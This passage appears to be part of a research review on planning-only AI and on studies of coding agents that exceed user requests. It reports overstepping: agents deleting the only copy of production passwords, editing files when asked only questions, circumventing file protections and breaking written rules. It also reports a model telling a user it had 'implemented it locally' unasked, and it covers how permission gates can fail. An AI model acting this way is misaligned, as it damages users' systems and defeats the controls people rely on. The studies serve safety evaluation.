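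Genewein and colleagues, writing at the other end of the period, reach a similar position. They think high ability can in theory be separated from agency, and give oracles and the Scientist AI as examples. In practice, they expect that pressure to reduce human oversight will push developers towards autonomy, and that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous agents. They also call a question-answering system an agent if it interacts with a lasting world, and treat its text as its actions. They use the word more loosely than Kenton and colleagues, since they apply it to any such system, however it chooses its answers.

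### Three ways to keep a model from acting

People who say that a model "only plans" may be relying on quite different restrictions.

| Restriction | What prevents an action | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No means to act | Nothing connects the model's text to the outside world | Somebody connects it, or carries out a harmful plan |
| A permission gate | Program code holds each action until a person or a classifier approves it | The approver passes a bad action, or the gate doesn't cover every route |
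| An instruction only to plan | The model complies | The model misreads the instruction or disregards it |

The tool AI that Karnofsky described had no means to act. Most coding agents can act but have an approval step, which users can loosen. An instruction not to act is the easiest restriction to add, and the only one of the three that depends on what training has done to the model.

Several coding tools have planning-only modes. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads through a project and proposes a plan, and the user decides whether it may start making changes. OpenAI's Codex CLI has a read-only setting. Users can't tell from a mode's name whether the software removes the editing commands, so that the model has no means to edit, or only adds an instruction to the prompt, so that the user is relying on the model to follow it.

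A planning mode also usually lets the model read files, some of which contain passwords. Qu and colleagues therefore count reading a sensitive file without authorisation as exceeding the request, even if the model changes nothing.

The separation in these modes is brief, because the same model normally carries out the plan once the user accepts it. The hospital's staff might notice while carrying out a plan that a step makes no sense, but here the planner and the executor share the same blind spots. Oota and colleagues found that models often depart from the plans they have written, so accepting a plan doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

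### Agents that go beyond the request

*Overeager Coding Agents* measures how often agents take actions the user did not authorise while doing a harmless job. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

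Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios and ran about 7,500 tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with six language models between them. They kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer alarms in it than a scripted reckless one. They judged each run by applying fixed rules to a record of the agent's commands and file changes. A person who rechecked 50 runs found nothing the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms.

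The researchers also tested what happens when the request leaves out what the agent may touch. They wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether this was stated, and ran them in Claude Code.

| Model | Exceeded the request, scope stated | Exceeded the request, scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

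The effect was large in these scenarios, but the researchers had picked them by hand. In the main set of 500, where the wording, files and traps also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 points instead of 17.1. Telling an agent its limits probably helps, but how much is very uncertain.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same seven researchers, searches more actively for failures. The researchers ran the same four products with five models, 500 times for each product-model pair. As results came in, their program shifted runs towards the kinds of scenario in which that pair had most often overstepped. It also added wording or files that encouraged the agent to overstep. The agent went beyond the request in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs, with rates from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. These figures measure how often the researchers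 could provoke the behaviour, so ordinary users should see it less.

Both studies found that the product around the model mattered more than the model. In SNARE, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the model for 21%, and the combination of the two for the rest. But the studies disagree sharply about which products are careful, even when those products run the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

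| Product | *Overeager Coding Agents* | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The first study attributes OpenHands' low rate to its tendency to ask before continuing. SNARE used a stricter rule that also flags any unrequested new or missing file, which may have affected OpenHands in particular. Under this rule, an agent would be flagged just for saving a copy of its plan. Neither column is a sound basis for choosing a product until someone explains the gap.

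Both studies count only what an agent does, so an agent that writes an unauthorised step into a plan but never carries it out gets a perfect score. This limitation matters more for a planning-only system, since a hospital manager would want to know about such a step in its plan.

### When the user only asks a question

None of these tests asked only for a plan. The closest is in the study by Lim and Neo, who wanted more realistic conditions. They cut off 100 real Claude Code sessions partway. A second model then continued each session, playing the user and making up the results of commands, while the model under test responded. They did this in three situations with three models, for a total of 900 audits. A judge model found a sample of the continuations about as realistic as the sessions they came from. The tested model voiced suspicion that it was in a test in only five audits.

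In one situation, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

A person who rechecked ten of these sessions agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the model had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't count. Leaving out such edits might cut the figures by nearly half, though ten sessions are too few to be confident. Most of the overstepping in the study was mild, with about seven in ten audits receiving the lowest score on a scale from 1 to 10.

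The users in these sessions hadn't told the model to leave the files alone, so an explicit request for a plan might work better. In another of the situations, the model needed to edit a file that turned out to be protected, and it got around the protection 87 to 94 percent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the protection for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. So a plain instruction to plan and change nothing would probably stop most unrequested edits, though not all of them with some models.

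Developers had trained all the models in these studies to carry out tasks with tools. The results therefore show how well a model that can act refrains from acting. They provide very little evidence about whether a model trained only to write plans would become an agent, because nobody tested one. The results are relevant to a hospital that uses a general-purpose model as its planner, since most such models are now trained to act.
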